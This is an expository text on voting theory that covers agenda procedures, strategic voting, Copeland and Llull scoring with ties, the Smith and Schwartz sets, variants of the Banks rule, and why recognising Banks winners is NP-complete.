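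A newly proposed candidate then changes the result only by beating everyone the method keeps from the existing agenda. Such a candidate also beats the one who was about to win, so a majority has a reason to make the proposal. Additions continue until no candidate outside the agenda beats everyone the method has kept. The winner is then a Banks winner among all the candidates, even if most of them were never on the agenda.

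Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, object that these members are short-sighted, because each proposes as if no further proposals would follow. In the running example, suppose C is the status quo. The two B-C-D-A voters might propose B, their favourite, since B beats C. But A beats both B and C, so the other three voters would then propose A, the first two voters' last choice.

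Dutta and colleagues therefore let members anticipate later proposals. They leave open who may speak when, requiring only that members expect sensible continuations from every possible agenda and that proposals stop only when no member prefers any expected continuation to the current result. Even so, strategic voters could have elected each winner from some complete agenda with the same status quo. With an added condition on which expectations are consistent, every candidate who could be elected in this way is a possible winner.

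The main step in their argument shows that if proposals stop with w about to win, but no complete extension of the agenda would elect w, at least one member has a reason to make another proposal. Any addition would lead to some other winner, y, whom a complete agenda would elect. That agenda also contains w, and strategic voters never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below another on the agenda. So at least one member must prefer y to w.

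The result can greatly reduce the number of possible winners. In one of their examples, three legislators each want a project for their own district, and all three districts share the cost of whatever gets built. Project 1 is the cheapest and project 3 the most expensive, and every legislator would rather build all three than none. The top cycle contains all eight possible packages. If the status quo is to build nothing, the packages that beat it are the three pairs and the full set. The package of projects 1 and 2 beats the other three, so it always wins.

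The status quo can also work against the person it favours. Suppose the status quo is project 1 alone, which is legislator 1's favourite package. It loses to building nothing, to building everything, and to building projects 2 and 3 together. The last of these beats the other two, so it wins. Legislator 1 then gets their worst possible package, paying for the two most expensive projects and benefiting from neither.

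Foresight in making proposals does less to limit who can win if members then vote sincerely. Dutta and colleagues give one example in which it rules out one member of the top cycle, but in another the committee can still elect a candidate whom every member ranks below the same rival.

### The simple agenda

Legislatures in the civil-law tradition more often use the *simple agenda*, also called the successive procedure, according to Brandt and colleagues. Candidates again come up in a fixed order, but members vote yes or no on each one. The first to get a majority wins at once. If members reject every candidate before the last, the last one wins.

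Because a "no" doesn't name an alternative, strategic voters compare the current candidate with whoever would win if they rejected it. They accept the candidate exactly when a majority prefers it to that eventual winner. The final decision is between the last two candidates, the one before it is between the third from last and the winner of those two, and so on back to the start. Sincere voters would make the same comparisons in an amendment agenda with the order reversed. The candidates that strategic voters can elect under some order of the simple agenda are therefore exactly the members of the top cycle.

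In the running example, the order C, D, A, B elects C. Members know that A would defeat B in the last vote, so if they reached D they would accept it, because D beats A. Rejecting C would therefore elect D. Four of the five members prefer C to D, so they accept C in the first vote, although all five prefer B to C. No amendment agenda could elect C when voters are strategic.

### Why no agenda yields Copeland's rule

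Amendment and simple agendas are both *binary agendas*, sequences of majority votes in which every vote has two branches and every path ends with a candidate. Several paths may end with the same candidate. If voters are strategic, we can find the winner by working back from the ends and letting a majority choose between the two results at each vote.

Moulin (1986) proved in *Choosing from a tournament* that no binary agenda for eight or more candidates always elects a candidate with the most wins. Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky note in *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees*, when surveying earlier work, that such agendas exist for up to seven candidates.

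The obstacle is a group of candidates who all have the same results against every outsider. Suppose we change only the results inside such a group. At each branching, the outcome is either the same outsider as before or still a member of the group. This is true at the ends of the paths, where nothing has changed, and it remains true as we work back, because each outsider either beats every member of the group or loses to every member. So if an outsider won the election before the change, the same outsider still wins.

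Nine candidates are enough to prove this. We reuse the tournament with 27 maximal chains, whose candidates form three groups of three. There is a cycle inside each group and another among the groups, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Each candidate has four wins, one inside its group and three outside it.

We can number the groups so that the agenda's winner is in the first. We then reverse one result in the second group so that one of its members beats the other two. That member has five wins and is the only Copeland winner, but the agenda still elects the same member of the first group, who has four wins.

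Fischer and colleagues use larger groups to measure how far an agenda's winner can fall short of the top score. With 101 candidates in each group, every candidate can start with 50 wins inside the group and 101 outside it. If the results then change so that one member of the second group beats everyone else in that group, this candidate has 201 wins, but the agenda still elects someone with 151. As the groups grow, the winner's share of the top score approaches 3/4, so no agenda can guarantee a fixed share above 3/4 for every number of candidates.

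In the other direction, Brandt and colleagues report that Sean Horan proved that some agendas always elect a candidate with at least 2/3 of the top score, though the proof does not show how to build them. The central theorem of Horan's *Implementation by Agenda Voting* is that an agenda can produce a given single-winner rule if, for every two tournaments, some agenda elects the rule's winner in both. The proof combines agendas by adding a vote between their winners, and uses algebra to show that enough combinations exist.

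Agendas we can write down may guarantee far less. In a knockout with 1,024 candidates, the winner may beat only the ten opponents it meets, although some candidate must beat at least 512 others. Iglesias, Ince and Loh raise the guarantee to 44 for the same number of candidates in *Computing with voting trees* (2012), and to about the square root of 2n for n candidates.

Suppose an agenda for n candidates guarantees that the winner beats at least k others. It can be used to build an agenda for n+k+1 candidates whose winner beats at least k+1 others. The new agenda sets aside one candidate, z, and runs the old agenda on every group of n from the remaining n+k. These contests produce at least k+1 different winners. If there were only k, some group of n would contain none of them, but that group must have a winner too. Each of these winners then meets z, and those who beat z meet one another.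 If z beats them all, z has at least k+1 wins. Otherwise the overall winner beats z as well as k others from its group. Repeating this step raises the guarantee by one each time, but the number of contests soon becomes enormous.

A returning officer can still collect rankings and count each candidate's pairwise wins. Moulin's theorem rules out only a sequence of majority votes that always leads strategic voters to a Copeland winner, so Copeland's rule has to rely on the rankings that voters submit.

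### What strategic voters have to know

Banks assumes that every voter can work out how all the others will vote. Miller and colleagues point out that voters need only the table of who beats whom for this, not everyone's full ranking. But with ten candidates that table has 45 results, and a mistake about one of them can leave a voter with a worse outcome. In the order B, A, D, C, the D-A-B-C voter has to know that C would defeat D. A voter who wrongly expected D to win the last vote would back D against A, and so elect C, the voter's last choice.

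Voters also have to trust one another to look ahead. If the order is B, C, D, A, then D wins only if both B-C-D-A voters vote against B, their favourite, when B meets D. If just one of them does, B beats D by 3 to 2 and then loses to A, whom both rank last.

Even a Condorcet winner can lose when some voters are sincere and others are strategic. Suppose three legislators vote first between a bill and an amended version, and then between the winner and the status quo.

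| Legislator | Ranking | First vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sincere | amended bill, bill, status quo | amended bill |
| 2, strategic | status quo, bill, amended bill | amended bill |
| 3, sincere | bill, status quo, amended bill | bill |

The original bill beats both alternatives by 2 to 1. It would win if all three legislators voted sincerely or if all three voted strategically. But here legislator 1 supports the amendment out of conviction and legislator 2 supports it to defeat the bill, so the amended bill advances and loses to the status quo.

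Something similar may have happened in the US House of Representatives in the 1950s. A bill would have given federal money to local schools, and an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell would have denied it to segregated ones. Dutta and colleagues treat the case as an approximate majority cycle, in which the amended bill beat the original, the original beat the status quo, and the status quo beat the amended bill. The House passed the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. If everyone had voted strategically, supporters of school funding would have rejected the amendment and passed the original bill.

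Arthur Denzau, William Riker and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1985 that some members voted sincerely because a vote against the amendment would have been hard to explain to their constituents. Dutta and colleagues add that some opponents of funding who also supported segregation may have voted for the amendment and then against the amended bill in the next round. On this account, members may have understood where the votes were leading and still not voted as Banks assumes, because they cared about how each vote looked as well as the final result.

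It is hard to tell from voting records how often members look ahead. If the agenda is a chain with its top candidate first, every candidate beats all those after it, so the winner of the current vote would also win the election. Strategic voters then vote as sincere voters would. Miller and colleagues show that strategic members tend to write agendas of this form, so members may have planned the whole sequence even if a long run of their votes looks sincere.

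## When a pair of candidates is tied

So far every pair of candidates has had a winner. With an even number of voters, a pair can tie, and in a small group this happens often. If six voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, they split three to three 31% of the time. The figure is 8% for a hundred voters and less than 0.1% for a million.

We can create a tie in the running example by adding a sixth ballot, C-D-A-B. The votes are now:

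| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 | 4 |
| **C** | 3 | 1 | – | 5 |
| **D** | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |

A and C tie at 3 to 3. The other five pairs have the same winners as before, each by at least two votes, so a seventh voter would break the tie between A and C without changing the winner of any other pair. The committee has only six members, so its rule must include a way to treat ties.

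### Points for a tie

Copeland's rule can give a candidate one point for each pairwise win and α points for each pairwise tie, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1. With α = 0, only wins count. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control* identifies α = 1 with Llull's rule and α = 1/2 with what people usually call Copeland voting, and examines how the choice of α affects attempts to rig an election.

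| | Wins | Ties | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1/2 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Llull's rule elects A, B and C. For any α below 1, B wins alone.

In the *Artifitium*, which Hägele and Pukelsheim translate, Llull gives both candidates a dot when their vote is tied. Ties would have been common in his chapter of sixteen, because an even number of electors, fourteen, vote on each pair. If all fourteen voted by coin toss, about 25 of the 120 comparisons would be tied.

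The text gives no reason for the second dot. The electors say under oath which of the two candidates is worthier, and in a tie they have found neither less worthy, so a dot may mean that a candidate was not found less worthy. This is a guess about Llull's thinking, but it fits the arithmetic. With m candidates and α = 1, a candidate's score is m−1 minus the number of losses, so Llull's rule elects whoever has the fewest losses.

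With α = 0, the rule elects whoever has the most wins. With α = 1/2, it elects whoever has the largest difference between wins and losses. If a candidate has w wins, l losses and t ties, then w + l + t = m − 1, so doubling the score w + t/2 and subtracting m − 1 gives w − l. Brandt and colleagues define the Copeland score as this difference in their work on computational complexity.

If no pair is tied, fewest losses, most wins and largest difference all pick the same candidates. With ties, they can pick different sole winners:

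| Candidate | Beats | Ties with | Loses to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | p, q, r | – | 1 + 3α |
| y | p, q | – | x, r | 2 |
| p | r | x, q | y | 1 + 2α |
| q | r | x, p | y | 1 + 2α |
| r | y | x | p, q | 1 + α |

The sole winner is y if α is below 1/3 and x if α is above it. They have equal scores at exactly 1/3, the value in football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw.

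The usual rule and Llull's can disagree in the same way. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five candidates, in which s beats t, t beats the other three, and every other pair is tied. Candidate t has 3 points, s has 1 + 3α, and the others have 3α each. The usual rule elects t by 3 points to 2.5, but Llull's elects s by 4 to 3.

### The case for each value

A Condorcet winner still wins alone, whatever the value of α. The main argument for α = 1, Llull's rule, is that whenever there are unbeaten candidates, they are exactly the winners, because only they get the maximum score of m−1. In the last example, s is the only unbeaten candidate, but the usual rule elects t instead, although s beats t.

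But an unbeaten candidate may have no wins. Suppose x ties with each of p, q and r, who beat one another in a cycle. Then x has 3α points and the others have 1 + α each. Llull's rule elects x alone, a strict count of wins elects the other three, and the usual rule elects all four. It isn't obvious that x deserves to win outright, since no majority prefers x to anyone. Llull's rule also gives a candidate no extra points for turning a tie into a win, and only takes a point from the opponent.

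A strict count has the opposite fault, since a candidate's score doesn't fall when a tie becomes a loss. It can also elect a candidate who would not have led however the ties were settled. Suppose y beats two candidates and loses to three, and those five all tie with one another. With α = 0, y is the sole winner with two wins, because nobody else has more than one. If majorities had settled the ten ties among the other five, those candidates would have had thirteen wins in total, including their three over y, so at least one of them would have had three or more.

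With α = 1/2, each pair is worth one point in total, whether it is tied or not. A candidate's score is also the number of wins it could expect if a coin toss decided each tie. Another argument for α = 1/2 uses the idea that led to Copeland's rule when there were no ties, that the results in a majority cycle cancel out. If they cancel out, turning every result in the cycle into a tie should make no difference. Each member of the cycle then exchanges a win and a loss for two ties, so its score changes by 2α − 1, which is zero only when α = 1/2.

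Henriet's 1985 characterization of Copeland's rule also uses α = 1/2, which Brandt and colleagues call arguably the most natural value. Anyone who accepts the reasons for counting wins has good reason to agree, but someone who mainly wants to protect unbeaten candidates should prefer Llull's rule.

### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

We can extend the top cycle to tied pairs in two ways, depending on whether a path may use ties. Thomas Schwartz described both versions.

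The *Smith set* is still the smallest dominant set, so its members must beat every outsider, and a tie is not enough. Equivalently, it consists of the candidates who can reach every other candidate along a path in which each step is a win or a tie.

The *Schwartz set* uses only wins. A nonempty group of candidates is unbeaten if nobody outside it beats anyone inside it. The Schwartz set contains the members of every unbeaten group that has no smaller unbeaten group inside it. Equivalently, a candidate A is in the set if A has a path of wins to every candidate who has a path of wins to A.

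Suppose two voters cast the ballots a-b-c and c-a-b. Both voters prefer a to b, and c ties with a and with b. The Smith set contains all three candidates because, with these ties, no smaller group beats every candidate outside it. The Schwartz set contains only a and c. No candidate beats a or c, so each is an unbeaten group of one. Any unbeaten group that contains b must also contain a, which beats b, so it has a smaller unbeaten group inside it.

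The Smith set thus elects b even though both voters prefer a. Without ties, the top cycle can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival only if there are at least four candidates. The Schwartz set doesn't elect b here, but it can elect such a candidate in other elections, because it too equals the top cycle when no pair is tied. In the six-ballot election, the Smith and Schwartz sets both contain all four candidates, because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

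The Schwartz set always lies inside the Smith set. To prove this, take an unbeaten group X with no smaller unbeaten group inside it. If X contained nobody from the Smith set, every member of the Smith set would beat every member of X, which is impossible because X is unbeaten. So X and the Smith set share some members. Nobody outside X beats these shared members, and nobody outside the Smith set does, so they form an unbeaten group. Since X contains no smaller unbeaten group, they must be all of X, and X lies inside the Smith set.

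A single tie can make the Schwartz and Smith sets very different. Suppose two voters submit a-b-c, one b-c-a and one c-a-b. Then a beats b by 3 to 1, b beats c by 3 to 1, and a ties with c. The Schwartz set contains only a, while the Smith set contains all three candidates. If the b-c-a voter had ranked a above c, a would have been the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set.

The same four ballots also show a weakness of the Schwartz set. When all three candidates run, a alone wins. If b withdraws, only the tie between a and c remains, and both win, so the withdrawal of one loser has turned another loser, c, into a winner. This violates *stability*, which Brandt and colleagues define as the requirement that a set of candidates is the winning set in each of two fields exactly when it is the winning set in the two fields combined. The field of a, b and c combines the field of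 a and b with the field of a and c. Since a alone wins in the combined field, stability would require a to win alone in both smaller fields, but a and c both win in the second.

The Smith set is stable because each of its members beats every candidate outside it, so removing the losers doesn't change the set. In the four-ballot election, every candidate is in the Smith set, so there are no losers to remove.

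Under the Schwartz set, the only evidence against c is that b beats it, and b itself loses to a. Without b, no remaining candidate beats c, so it would be strange to reject c. A supporter of the Schwartz set can therefore accept the failure as a reasonable response to losing that evidence. The objection is stronger if someone can decide whether b runs, because b cannot win but determines whether a wins outright.

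The choice between the Smith and Schwartz sets also matters when combining the top cycle with Copeland's rule. For every value of α, the Copeland winners are in the Smith set, for the same reason as when no pair is tied. But the usual Copeland winner can lie outside the Schwartz set. In the five-candidate example with s and t, the Schwartz set contains only s, but the Copeland winner is t.

### Ties and the Banks rule

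When some pairs are tied, we have to decide whether two tied candidates may belong to the same chain, and whether a tie is enough to keep an outsider from joining at the top. Banks and Bordes (1988), in *Voting games, indifference, and consistent sequential choice rules*, present four versions of the Banks rule that allow for ties. Each version gives the candidates a committee can end up choosing if it searches through them one after another, much like the committee with a memory.

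Version B1 keeps the original test. A candidate x wins if x heads a list in which each candidate beats all those after it, and no candidate beats everyone on the list. Two tied candidates cannot both be on the list, and an outsider who ties with anyone on it does not beat everyone on it, so that outsider does not stop x from winning. In the six-ballot election, the lists A-B, B-D and D-A still pass the test and B still covers C, so B1 elects A, B and D, as in the running example. A covered candidate still cannot win, so neither can a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

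Banks and Bordes also prove that two of their four versions describe what strategic voters can elect under an amendment agenda, given two different assumptions about tied votes. A tied vote can go to the newcomer or to the candidate already standing, and the choice affects who can win. In the six-ballot election, the 24 possible orders give these results:

| Winner | Tied votes go to the newcomer | Tied votes go to the candidate standing |
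|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 0 |

The order C, D, B, A shows how this happens. In the last vote A would defeat B and lose to D, whatever the convention, but would tie with C. When ties go to the newcomer, A would win that vote against C, so if C won the opening vote, A would be the final winner. The opening vote is therefore a choice between A and D, and D wins. When ties go to the candidate standing, C would survive against A. C would also survive the earlier vote against B, because a win for B would make A the final winner and the voters are evenly divided between A and C. The opening vote is then a choice between C and D, and C wins by 5 to 1.

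A committee's standing orders may contain a rule about tied votes that members rarely think about, but here that rule determines whether C or D has any chance of winning.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, give tied votes to the newcomer. The earliest proposals come up for a vote last in their agenda, so this rule favours early proposals, and they consider that natural. Shepsle and Weingast's method then works as before if we keep a candidate only when it beats everyone kept so far, and the result is B1.

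They apply this version to dividing money among three people who each care only about their own share, as in the earlier example with ten coins. Ties are common even though the number of voters is odd. The divisions 5, 3, 2 and 5, 2, 3 are tied because the first person is indifferent and the other two disagree. The top cycle contains every division, but the Banks rule excludes 9, 1, 0.

Ties are the reason. The division 9, 1, 0 beats only those that give the second person nothing and the first at most eight coins. Any two of these are tied, because the first and third persons have opposite preferences and the second is indifferent. A list headed by 9, 1, 0 can therefore contain only one other division, and some third division always beats both. For instance, 4, 2, 4 beats both 9, 1, 0 and 7, 0, 3. But Dutta and colleagues prove that the share of all divisions that the Banks rule elects approaches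 100% as the units become smaller.

Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, offers another set of four versions, based on what may count as a chain. In each version we look for groups that satisfy a condition and that we cannot enlarge without violating it. The winners are the candidates whom nobody in their own group beats. The conditions are:

- **Decided:** every pair in the group has a winner, and there is no cycle. This gives the same winners as B1.
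- **Layered:** the group falls into levels. Candidates on the same level tie, and each candidate beats everyone on lower levels.
- **Transitive:** whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. Ties may occur in any other place.
- **Acyclic:** there is no cycle of wins.

These are all equivalent when no pair is tied. With ties, they give different results in the elections we have already met:

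| Condition | Six ballots | a-b-c and c-a-b | The four ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | A, B, D | a, c | a, b |
| Layered | A, B, C, D | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Transitive | A, B, C, D | a, c | a, b, c |
| Acyclic | A, B, C | a, c | a |

In the six-ballot election, the decided groups that we cannot enlarge are B-C-D, A-B and D-A. The acyclic groups that we cannot enlarge are A, B and C, headed by A; B, C and D, headed by B; and A, C and D, headed by C because C beats D, D beats A, and C and A tie. The tie allows C to join D and A, so D no longer wins.

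The first condition gives an awkward result in the four-ballot election, where a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie. The pair b-c is a decided group that a cannot join, because a does not beat c. So b wins, although a beats b and nobody beats a. If a had also beaten c, a would have won alone. The acyclic version avoids this by treating all three candidates as one group with a at its head. Duggan shows that with finitely many candidates, the acyclic version always elects at least one member of the Schwartz set.

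The layered version looks hard to defend after the two-ballot election, where it elects b although both voters prefer a to b. Because b and c tie, they form a group of their own, and a cannot join them without breaking the levels. The choice between the decided and acyclic versions is less clear. The decided version is closest to Banks's original definition and corresponds to a voting procedure, but the acyclic version treats an unbeaten candidate better in this example.

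### Settling the ties in every possible way

We can extend each rule to handle ties without redefining it. We give each tied pair a winner in every possible combination, apply the rule to each resulting tournament, and elect every candidate who wins at least once. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein call this the *conservative extension* in *Extending Tournament Solutions*. With t tied pairs, there are 2ᵗ combinations.

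The six-ballot election has one tied pair and so two tournaments:

| Rule | If A beats C | If C beats A | Conservative extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B | B, C | A, B, C |
| Top cycle | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Banks | A, B, D | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

If A beats C, we have the original running example. If C beats A, then C has two wins, and the maximal chains are B-C-D, C-D-A and A-B. D is no longer a Banks winner because it beats only A, and C beats both A and D.

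Under the conservative extension of any of the rules here, a Condorcet winner still wins alone, because their results are the same however the ties are broken. Electing everybody whenever any pair is tied would be simpler, but Brandt and colleagues reject this because it can elect other candidates alongside a Condorcet winner. If a beats both b and c, a tie between b and c should not make them winners.

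The main attraction is that many good properties of the original rule carry over. Suppose that extra support never hurts a winner under the original rule, and that x wins under some combination. If x goes from tying with y to beating y, we look at the same combination with x beating y. Either nothing has changed or x has gained a win, so x still wins.

The argument for removing losers is similar. Suppose the original rule gives the same winners after any losers withdraw. Anyone who loses under the conservative extension loses in every combination, so removing that candidate doesn't change the winners in any of them. Stability carries over too. New definitions made for particular rules may not preserve these properties, as the Schwartz set shows. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) gives another example of a rule that loses a property when extended to ties, in this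 case one concerning groups of similar candidates.

For the top cycle, the conservative extension is exactly the Smith set. If x is in the Smith set, we can build a tree of wins and ties that leads from x to every other candidate. We settle each tie in the tree in favour of the candidate nearer to x. No pair appears twice in the tree, so these choices do not conflict, and x now reaches everyone through wins. Conversely, if x reaches everyone through wins after we settle the ties, the same paths consisted of wins and ties beforehand, so x is in the Smith set.

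For Copeland's rule, the extension differs from the count of wins and ties at every value of α. Brandt and colleagues prove that the extension always includes the winners of that count if α is at least 1/2, but not if α is smaller. A value of 1/2 is enough because we can let a winner of the count win all of his or her ties, and settle the rest so that each other candidate wins half of theirs, rounded up if necessary. Nobody can then overtake the winner. In the earlier example with six candidates, y won the strict count with two wins but could not have led however the ties were settled, which is a further argument against small values of α.

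All four of Banks and Bordes's versions lie inside the conservative extension of the Banks rule. To prove this for B1, suppose x heads a list and no candidate beats everyone on it. Each candidate outside the list then loses to or ties with someone on it. If we settle those ties in favour of the list's members, every outsider loses to at least one of them, so x is a Banks winner in the resulting tournament. When there are no ties, the withdrawal of losers never creates a new winner under the Banks rule. B3 and B4 lack this property.

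These advantages come with larger winning sets, which can include candidates who seem to have no claim to win. In the election with the ballots a-b-c and c-a-b, one way of breaking the ties has b beating c and c beating a. Together with a's win over b, this makes a cycle, in which every rule elects all three candidates. So b wins under the conservative extensions of both Copeland's rule and the Banks rule, although both voters prefer a to b. Neither B1 nor the count of wins and ties elects b, whatever the value of α.

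Brandt and colleagues accept that the extension selects rather large sets of winners and that more selective versions may be just as good. They offer it as proof that a reasonable extension exists, so that theorists can study tournaments without worrying that ties will undermine their results. It serves that purpose well, but for a committee of six it too often adds winners when a pair is tied.

### Pairs whose result is unknown

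The same calculation is more natural when some results are missing. If the six-member committee has compared every pair except A and C, the candidates who could still win are exactly the members of the conservative extension. Theorists call these candidates *possible winners*. *Necessary winners* are those who win whatever the missing results turn out to be.

Under Copeland's rule, A, B and C are possible winners and B is a necessary winner. If the committee will accept any Copeland winner, it can elect B without holding the last vote. Under the Banks rule, all four candidates are possible winners, and A and B are necessary winners.

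We can sometimes avoid trying every combination. To test whether x is a possible Copeland winner, we first let x win all of its missing comparisons, which fixes its score. Each remaining comparison must then give a win to one of its two candidates, without any candidate ending up with more wins than x. This is a standard problem about sending goods through a network with limited capacity, which computers solve quickly. In the six-candidate example, y has two wins, so the other five candidates could have at most ten wins in total. There are thirteen wins to divide among them, so y can't be a Copeland winner.

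Brandt and colleagues report that possible winners are also easy to find for the top cycle. A fast general method is unlikely for the Banks rule, because testing whether a given candidate wins is already hard when every result is known.

Including every candidate who might win is easier to justify when results are missing than when candidates are really tied. The committee can still find out a missing result, and it would be unfair to eliminate A before the vote between A and C. A tie is already a result showing that the committee is evenly divided, and there may be no hidden majority for either side.

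If the results are missing because ballots are missing, we also cannot treat the pairs as independent. Suppose two ballots, a-b-c and c-b-a, have arrived and a third is still to come. All three pairs are tied, so the last ballot will decide each one. If we settle the pairs separately, two of the eight combinations are cycles in which all three candidates win. But a single ballot cannot contain a cycle, so whoever the last voter ranks first will be a Condorcet winner.

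## Finding one Banks winner and testing a given candidate

Hudry showed in *A note on “Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize”* (2004) that a single pass through the candidates is enough to find a Banks winner. We take the candidates in any order, keep the first, and keep each later one who beats everyone kept so far. The last candidate we keep is a Banks winner.

In the running example, alphabetical order gives D. We keep A, skip B and C because both lose to A, and keep D because it beats A. The reverse order gives B. We keep D, C and B in turn, and skip A because it loses to D.

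The steps are the same as in reading an amendment agenda backwards. The proof is also the same, because the candidates we keep form a chain and no candidate beats every member of the chain.

The procedure checks each pair at most once, when it reaches the later of the two candidates. With a hundred candidates, it checks at most 4,950 results. Hudry describes the running time as linear in the size of the tournament because it grows no faster than the number of pairs.

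### Too many chains to list

If alphabetical order gives D, we know that D is a Banks winner, but not whether A is one too. As with agendas, each Banks winner wins under some order. But ten candidates have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a candidate who doesn't win under a thousand of them may still win under another.

Listing the maximal chains is less work, because many orders lead to the same chain. *Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments* (Gaspers and Mnich, 2009) counts the minimal sets of candidates whose removal leaves no cycle, and the candidates who remain form a maximal chain. The largest possible number of maximal chains is 7 for five candidates, 21 for seven and 43 for nine. For large m, it lies between about 1.5448ᵐ and 1.6740ᵐ.

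The lower figure comes from a tournament of seven candidates, numbered 0 to 6 around a circle, in which each beats the candidates one, two and four places further on. Candidate 0 beats 1, 2 and 4, who form a cycle, so 0 heads three maximal chains (0-1-2, 0-2-4 and 0-4-1). Every other candidate also heads three, which makes 21 in total. If we stack ten copies of this tournament, with everyone in a higher copy beating everyone in a lower one, a maximal chain combines one maximal chain from each copy. The resulting 70 candidates have 21¹⁰ maximal chains, or nearly 17 trillion.

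Yet the Banks winners of this large tournament are easy to find, because the top copy is the top cycle and all seven of its members win. So having too many chains to list doesn't prove that there is no faster way to test a candidate.

### Woeginger's theorem

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP.

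Woeginger (2003), in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*, proved that deciding whether a given candidate is a Banks winner is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can confirm a "yes" from a suitable chain by checking that the candidate heads it and that nobody beats all its members. To prove that it is NP-hard, Woeginger translated the problem of colouring a network with three colours, so that linked points always differ, into a problem about elections. *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard* gives a simpler translation, starting from a problem in logic called 3SAT, and Brandt and colleagues adopt it in their survey.

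A 3SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three literals. A literal is a variable, such as p, or its negation, "not p". The question is whether we can make each variable true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. Here is a formula with two clauses, writing p′ for "not p" and q′ for "not q":

- p or q or r
- p′ or q′ or s

The translation produces an election with eleven candidates. There is one for each of the six literals, a separator u, three rivals R₁, R₂ and R₃, and the candidate x whom we want to test. The results are:

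- x beats the six literals and u, but loses to all three rivals.
- R₁ loses to p, q and r, and beats u and the other literals.
- R₂ loses to u and beats all the literals.
- R₃ loses to p′, q′ and s, and beats u and the other literals.
- p, q and r beat u, and u beats p′, q′ and s.
- p, q and r beat p′, q′ and s, except that p′ beats p and q′ beats q.

The results among the rivals, and among the literals of one clause, do not affect the argument.

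To prove that x is a Banks winner, we need a chain with x at the top, and no rival may beat every candidate in it. Everyone below x must be a literal or u. The chain must contain at least one of p, q and r, because only they can stop R₁ from beating the whole chain. It must also contain u to stop R₂, and at least one of p′, q′ and s to stop R₃. The chain therefore contains a literal from each clause.

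The chain cannot contain both a literal and its negation. If it contained p and p′, it would also contain u, and these three form a cycle because p beats u, u beats p′, and p′ beats p. The same applies to q and q′. We can therefore make every literal in the chain true without contradiction, and each clause then has a true literal.

Conversely, any solution of the formula gives a chain. If p and s are true, the chain is x-p-u-s, in which each candidate beats all those after it. R₁ loses to p, R₂ to u and R₃ to s, so x is a Banks winner. Seven of the nine ways to take one literal from each clause give such a chain. The other two pair p with p′ or q with q′.

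Longer formulas work the same way, with a separator between neighbouring clauses and a rival for each clause and each separator. A formula with k clauses becomes an election with 6k−1 candidates, so the translation is quick. A fast test for Banks winners would solve every 3SAT formula quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

In these elections it is easy to find a Banks winner other than x. If Hudry's procedure starts with x, it returns one of the rivals, because only they beat x. It can return x only if it considers the right literals before x or any rival, and choosing those literals amounts to solving the formula.

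### Five voters are enough

McGarvey's theorem supplies ballots for the elections in the proof, but it may need a great many voters. A small committee cannot produce every tournament, so testing might have been easy when few people vote. Bachmeier and colleagues proved that it is still NP-hard with five voters. Their method gives these ballots for the example:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | p-q-r-R₁-u-R₂-p′-q′-s-R₃-x |
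| 2 | x-s-q′-p′-R₃-u-R₂-r-q-p-R₁ |
| 3 | p′-p-q′-q-r-s-u-x-R₁-R₂-R₃ |
| 4 | R₃-R₂-R₁-x-u-s-r-q′-q-p′-p |
| 5 | R₃-R₂-R₁-x-p-q-r-u-p′-q′-s |

The fifth ballot orders every pair correctly except the seven in which a literal or the separator should beat a rival, and the two in which p′ should beat p and q′ should beat q. Voters 1 and 2 both order those seven pairs correctly and disagree on all others. Voters 3 and 4 both order the other two correctly and disagree on the rest. When either Voters 1 and 2 or Voters 3 and 4 agree, they outvote the fifth voter. The fifth voter decides the remaining pairs, and every result is 3 to 2.

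The same plan works for a longer formula if, for each variable, all the clauses that contain it come before those that contain its negation. Without this order, a p′ candidate might have to beat a p candidate from an earlier clause, who has to beat a p′ candidate from a still earlier one. Two voters who agreed on both wins would also rank the later p′ above the earlier one, but the earlier one should beat the later one. Bachmeier and colleagues therefore show how to rewrite any formula in the required order by replacing each clause with six new ones.

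The theorem extends to any larger odd number of voters, since we can add pairs of voters with opposite ballots, but it does not cover three voters. Bachmeier and colleagues have in mind applications such as combining the results of a few search engines, where each engine is a voter and the web pages are the candidates. The difficulty comes from the number of candidates, and the number of voters does not matter once we have the table of results.

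### Shortcuts

The theorem implies that no method is fast on every tournament unless P equals NP, meaning every problem in NP has a fast solution. Many tournaments are still easy, and several shortcuts can reduce the work.

We can start by finding the top cycle, which is quick, and removing everyone else. Dey (2018) notes in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that this leaves the Banks winners unchanged. Outsiders beat nobody in the top cycle, so adding them to a member's chain can never help it stop a rival.

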